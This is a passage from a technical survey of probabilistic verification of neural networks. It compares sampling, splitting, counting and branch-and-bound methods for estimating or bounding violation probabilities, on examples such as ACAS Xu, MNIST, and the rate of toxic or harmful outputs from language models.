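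The grouping determines how much the estimates vary, and a poor one makes the method worse than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues measured this for toxic continuations of one story prompt, which have a probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. They repeated each run 40 times, generating 14,336 texts each time. The gain is the number of plain samples that would give the same accuracy as one sample from the method.

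| How the method groups unfinished texts | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By how toxic the text is so far | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity from the eighth checkpoint | 2.16 |

The best gain is slightly more than a factor of two, compared with 800,000 in the pixel example. The gain is smaller partly because the event is far less rare, and partly because the opening of a story gives little sign of whether it will turn toxic, whereas the score of a perturbed image shows directly how close it is to a counterexample. Even with the best grouping, the estimates had a standard deviation of $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$, which is larger than the probability itself. The reference value also has a relative error of about 28%, because it comes from about a million plain samples, which at this rate contain only 13 toxic stories.

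They also tested harmful requests on two larger models. In 10,000 plain samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to a request about illegal goods 0.25% of the time. The method's estimates averaged 0.31%, with 1,024 samples per run. One rival method, which first learns a biased distribution, returned 0 in every run.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) make the prompt random instead. The model always outputs the highest-scoring token, so each prompt has exactly one answer, and they estimate how often a random prompt leads to a particular token. This is closer to the image case, with a random input and a fixed network. Their score also has the familiar form, the target token's score minus the best other token's. But the prompts come from a whole class of texts, such as computer code, rather than from the neighbourhood of one text.

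Splitting does not work directly on prompts, because there is no small random step from one word to another. Parulekar and Liu therefore apply it to the model's activations, the list of 512 numbers that the network computes just before it scores the tokens. They fit a probability distribution to the activations from real prompts and use splitting to estimate the probability that activations drawn from it lead to the target token.

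The tests covered probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ on models with one, two and four layers, using reference values from $2^{32}$ (about four billion) random prompts. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, that many prompts contain only about four hits. Methods that search among actual prompts often found no hits and returned 0. An earlier method that recombines parts of real activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting did better under a measure that weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, while the earlier method did better under one that penalised underestimates heavily.

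These comparisons are with other estimators, so they do not show how much splitting reduces the number of samples needed compared with plain sampling. The fitted distribution also adds an error that more samples cannot remove, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of their worst underestimates to it. The algorithm samples activations instead of text, so a positive estimate does not come with a prompt to run to confirm the failure.

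## Proving bounds on the violation probability

Sampling estimates always leave some doubt. A verifier can instead prove that the violation probability $p$ lies between two limits, such as 4.7% and 15.6%. But computing $p$ exactly is at least as hard as answering the yes-or-no question, and probably much harder.

### Counting is at least as hard as deciding

*The #DNN-Verification Problem*, by Marzari and colleagues, defines a version of verification that counts the counterexamples in the input region. It limits each input value to finitely many settings, for example by rounding to three decimal places. Dividing the count by the total number of inputs in the region gives the violation probability when all inputs are equally likely.

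Counting the counterexamples is at least as hard as the yes-or-no check, because the count shows whether any exist. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting them is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and a fast method for any #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Counting can be hard even when deciding is easy. For example, if every clause of a logic formula joins two variables instead of three, a computer can quickly find a satisfying assignment if one exists, but counting all of them is still #P-complete.

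Their proof uses the 3-SAT correspondence described earlier and assumes that every input is 0 or 1. With continuous inputs, the counterexamples in the earlier 3-SAT network have no volume. We can fix this by slightly changing the network, replacing each clause term, such as ReLU(c − a − b), with 2 ReLU(c − a − b − ½), and counting $s \ge -\tfrac14$ as a violation. Every satisfying assignment then has a small region of counterexamples around its corner. With three variables, each region fills 1/384 of the ball, so an exact value of $p$ gives the number of satisfying assignments. The two-clause formula has six, so $p = 6/384 \approx 1.6\%$.

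Rough estimates are easier to get. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random samples give an estimate within one percentage point of $p$ with 99% confidence, for any network and any input model. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because an estimate with an error of one point can be too coarse to recover the count, as in the earlier example with 20 variables and one solution.

Achieving relative accuracy is hard for the same reason. A method that always comes within a factor of two of $p$ must return 0 when $p$ is 0 and a positive number otherwise, so it would also solve 3-SAT.

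### Counting one small part and scaling up

Marzari and colleagues first give an exact algorithm. It uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains a counterexample, and then whether it contains an input that is not a counterexample. If the region contains both, the algorithm halves it and repeats the two checks on each half. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took more than three hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

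Their approximate method, CountingProVe, adapts an idea from counting the solutions of logic formulas:

1. **Sample.** Draw random inputs from the region and keep the counterexamples.
2. **Split.** Pick one input variable and cut the region at the median value of those counterexamples, so that each side holds about half of them.
3. **Choose.** Keep one side at random, with equal chances, and discard the other.
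4. **Count.** Repeat these steps until the region is small enough to count exactly.
5. **Scale up.** After $k$ splits, multiply the count by $2^k$, and then by a safety factor $2^{-\beta}$.
6. **Take the lowest.** Run the whole procedure $t$ times and keep the lowest result.

If three counterexamples remain after ten splits, the estimate before the safety factor is $3 \times 2^{10} = 3{,}072$. Each counterexample remains after $k$ splits with probability $2^{-k}$, so multiplying the remaining count by $2^k$ gives the correct total on average, even if the splits are uneven.

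The safety factor turns this average into a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds $r$ times its average with probability at most $1/r$. A single run is therefore too high with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$, and all $t$ runs are too high with probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, the latter bound is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. Running the method on the safe inputs instead gives an upper bound on the violation probability.

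On a two-input network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, CountingProVe gave an interval of 54.1% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. Marzari and colleagues also ran it on 34 of the ACAS Xu networks, the five-input aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had verified. The intervals were 2.8 percentage points wide on average, and each took about four hours.

Plain sampling would do much better here. If the true rate is 3.5%, a million samples give a 99% confidence interval of about ±0.05 percentage points. Running them takes ten seconds at 100,000 network runs per second. CountingProVe drew more than a million samples just to choose where to split.

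The method also does not help with rare violations. For a property that every ACAS Xu network satisfies, the true violation rate is 0, but the five reported intervals ran from 0% to between 2.3% and 2.9%. The safety factor makes some gap unavoidable. Even if every input is safe and every split is perfect, the lower bound on the safe share is $2^{-0.02}$, or 98.6%, so the upper bound on the violation rate is 1.4%. Reducing that bound to one in a million with 99% confidence takes a much smaller β and about 4.6 million runs of the method, each with an exact count. Plain sampling needs the same number of samples to rule out a rate of one in a million, but each sample takes only a single run of the network.

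### Closing in from both sides

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) gives limits on the violation probability $p$ that don't depend on chance. Its tool, PV, splits the input region into boxes and bounds $s$ on each box, as an ordinary verifier does. A box is safe if the upper bound is below 0, unsafe if the lower bound is at least 0, and undecided otherwise. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower limit on $p$, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper limit.

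Take a network with two inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1:

$$s(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.6$$

The counterexamples fill the triangle where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.6$, so $p$ is exactly 8%. Dividing the region into equal squares gives these limits:

| Squares | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Limits on $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% to 25% |
| 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 0% to 18.8% |
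| 64 | 54 | 3 | 7 | 4.7% to 15.6% |
| 256 | 228 | 15 | 13 | 5.9% to 10.9% |
| 1,024 | 933 | 66 | 25 | 6.4% to 8.9% |

If the requirement is that $p$ is at most 20%, the verifier can stop at 16 squares, before it has proved any of them unsafe. A requirement of at most 5% fails at 256 squares, and one of at most 10% passes at 1,024. If the threshold is exactly 8%, the bounds keep getting closer to it but never show whether the requirement holds. The proof that PV always finishes therefore excludes cases where $p$ equals the threshold.

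Checking $p$ against a threshold can also be easier than a yes-or-no check. Suppose a verifier has proved 99.7% of a ball safe and cannot settle the rest. It has proved that $p$ is at most 0.3%, which meets a threshold of 1%, even though the undecided boxes may contain counterexamples and the yes-or-no question is still open. If the threshold is $10^{-12}$, however, the verifier has to settle nearly all of those boxes, and rare counterexamples again become a problem.

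The number of inputs matters more than the rarity in the table, because the undecided squares lie along the boundary where $s = 0$. Each time the side of a square halves, the gap roughly halves and the number of undecided squares roughly doubles, from 7 to 13 to 25. With $n$ inputs, the number of undecided boxes can grow by a factor of about $2^{n-1}$ at each halving, which is 16 for five inputs and $2^{783}$ for an MNIST image.

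PV reduces the work by always splitting the undecided boxes with the highest probability. It needs an input distribution with a formula for the probability of a box. This includes distributions with independent inputs and many with dependent inputs. To handle correlated Gaussian noise, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer in front of the network to turn independent noise into correlated noise. On an ACAS Xu robustness benchmark, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes reported for an earlier tool on faster hardware. PV's proofs do not yet account for rounding errors in the probability calculations.

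Boxes that follow the safety boundary leave less of the input space undecided. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use sampling to choose where to cut. They draw random inputs, keep mostly those with scores near the safety boundary, and fit a regression tree, which cuts the input space along one input at a time. A standard verifier then checks each resulting box, so an unlucky sample can slow the method but can't make its results wrong.

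On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the new method left gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between its lower and upper bounds, and took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes per network. The simpler strategy of halving the longest side of each box did not finish within two hours on any network. ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through a ReLU network, left gaps of 4.6 to 12.0 points and took longer, although it ran on a CPU while the new method used a GPU.

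The wider interval was still useful, because ProbStar proved a higher minimum for the violation probability on eight of the nine networks. On network 1-6, it proved that $p$ is at least 0.28%. The new method could not prove that any violation exists on that network, but it did prove that $p$ is at most 1.53%. Together, the two results place $p$ between 0.28% and 1.53%.

The remaining gaps consist of many tiny undecided boxes. The method stops when none of them has a probability above $10^{-5}$, so a gap of 7.6 percentage points must contain more than 7,600 boxes. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 neurons, where the cutoff was $10^{-3}$, the gaps ranged from 8 to 65 points, so the widest interval gives almost no information about the true probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still performs poorly in high dimensions in the worst case.

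Boxes also show where a network fails, which a single probability does not. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used them to map the unsafe inputs of networks trained to navigate. These inputs were sometimes concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing would probably miss, and the regions moved unpredictably during training.

### One linear bound for the whole ball

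For the classifier that adds up 784 pixels, Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper limit on $p$ without boxes or samples. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, extend this calculation to deep networks. An incomplete verifier can find a linear function that is never below $s$ anywhere in the ball:

$$s(x) \le a \cdot x + d$$

If this function equals $-m$ at the original image and each pixel changes by an independent, symmetric random amount of at most ε, then

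$$p \le \exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\varepsilon^2 \sum_i a_i^2}\right)$$

The linear function comes from an ordinary robustness check, so the bound takes almost no extra computation. But if the function is far above $s$, as often happens in deep networks, the bound on $p$ is much too high or uninformative.

Weng and colleagues measured how much larger the certified radius becomes when the network may fail on 0.01% of perturbations, compared with a worst-case radius computed from the same kind of linear bounds. On MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the radius grew by 76% with two layers, 47% with three and 34% with four. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it grew by only 11%.

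On the two-layer MNIST network, raising the allowed failure rate from 0.01% to 95% increased the radius only from 0.0556 to 0.0582. The looseness of the linear bound limits the radius much more than the random noise does.

For Gaussian noise, the results are approximations instead of proofs. The linear bound holds only inside the ball, and Weng and colleagues set the noise so that each pixel stays within ε about 99.7% of the time. If 784 pixels vary independently, at least one changes by more than ε in about 88% of draws, which puts the input outside the ball.

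### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Dividing the input region into boxes is impractical for images with thousands of input values, but a verifier can split on neurons instead. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem by whether a chosen ReLU is on or off, as in the earlier branch-and-bound example, and adds up the probabilities of the parts to bound $p$. The bounds are exact once every neuron is fixed as on or off in every part, so the method finishes after finitely many splits.

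They tested whether, under Gaussian noise, a network scores the right class above one randomly chosen wrong class with probability at least 0.95. Each check had a 120-second limit on a graphics card. One version of BaB-prob splits the earliest layers first, and the other scores neurons by how much splitting them should improve the bounds. The table shows the share of checks each method settled, out of 30 for each image network.

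| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, earliest layer | BaB-prob, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |

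BaB-prob did best on images, and PV did best on ACAS Xu, where splitting the five inputs is still practical. PROVEN settled fewer checks but took less than a tenth of a second on each of these networks. Wang and Tsiotras also tried a method based on semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation. It ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 check and out of time on every ACAS Xu check.

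The BaB-prob results are not strictly proofs, because Wang and Tsiotras used 100,000 random samples to estimate the probability that an input falls in each part. Each part is defined by several linear conditions on the input, and the exact probability of meeting them all is slow to compute in high dimensions. More than 99.5% of the answers had a statistical confidence above 99.99%.

This weakens the case for using the method at a threshold of 0.95. Running the network on 100,000 noisy images would estimate $p$ to within about 0.2 percentage points with 99% confidence. If $p$ is very small, 90 samples without a failure are enough to show with 99% confidence that $p$ is below 5%. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to find the correct answers for their smallest networks. Their experiments are good evidence that splitting neurons gives tighter bounds on large networks, but a user with this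 threshold would get an answer sooner by sampling.

### Using a proof to decide where to sample

Proofs can also be combined with sampling. Mangal proposed an early version of this in 2019 for the requirement that when two likely inputs are close together, the network's outputs should usually be close too. The algorithm uses abstract interpretation, which computes with whole sets of inputs at once, to find regions that together contain every violation. These regions may also contain many pairs that meet the requirement, so the algorithm samples inside them and weights the results by how likely each region is. The paper reports no experiments.

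Sampling only the regions that a verifier cannot prove safe can greatly reduce the number of samples needed when violations are rare. Suppose a verifier proves a ball safe except for regions with a total probability of one in a million, and half the points in those regions are counterexamples. Then the violation probability $p$ is $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 samples inside those regions, compared with 200 million over the whole ball. The proof also rules out violations everywhere else, whereas multilevel splitting could miss an isolated region of counterexamples. However, reducing the unproved regions to one in a million is difficult and may be impossible when the network has many input variables.

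Using samples inside the proof is riskier. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) computes linear bounds from the range of values each neuron takes on random inputs. These ranges are narrower than the proved ones, and the certified radii were up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. But a rare counterexample may push a neuron outside its sampled range, and random samples will seldom reveal this.

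### When a proof is worth the computation

The methods differ in what they guarantee and in the size of problem they can handle:

| Method | Guarantee | Input model | Largest problems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountingProVe | At least 99% confidence | Uniform | 5 inputs, 300 neurons; 10 inputs, 64 neurons |
| PROVEN | Certain for bounded noise, approximate for Gaussian | Independent bounded noise, or Gaussian | Image networks with about 10,000 neurons |
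| PV | Certain, apart from rounding | Any with a formula for the probability of a box | Best with few inputs; also settles some image checks |
| BaB-prob | Certain in theory, usually above 99.99% confidence in tests | General in theory, Gaussian in tests | Image networks with about 10,000 neurons |
| Regression-tree boxes | Certain, apart from rounding | Gaussian | 5 inputs, 300 neurons; 9 inputs, 100 neurons |
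| Mangal's proposal | Proof outside the sampled regions, estimate inside | Any known distribution | None |

Certainty alone is a weak reason to prefer a proof, because sampling can make the chance of error extremely small with little computation. With about 142,000 samples, the chance that the estimate is more than one percentage point away from $p$ is one in a trillion. At 100,000 runs per second, this takes less than two seconds.

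A proof has a larger advantage over sampling when the threshold is very small. The car in the earlier example needs a failure rate of about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. Confirming this with 99% confidence takes at least 1.5 billion samples, whereas a tight enough linear bound could prove it in one step. The experiments have not come close to this level. PROVEN's strictest setting allowed failures on 0.01% of perturbations, BaB-prob's tests allowed 5%, and the regression-tree method always left a gap of more than one percentage point.
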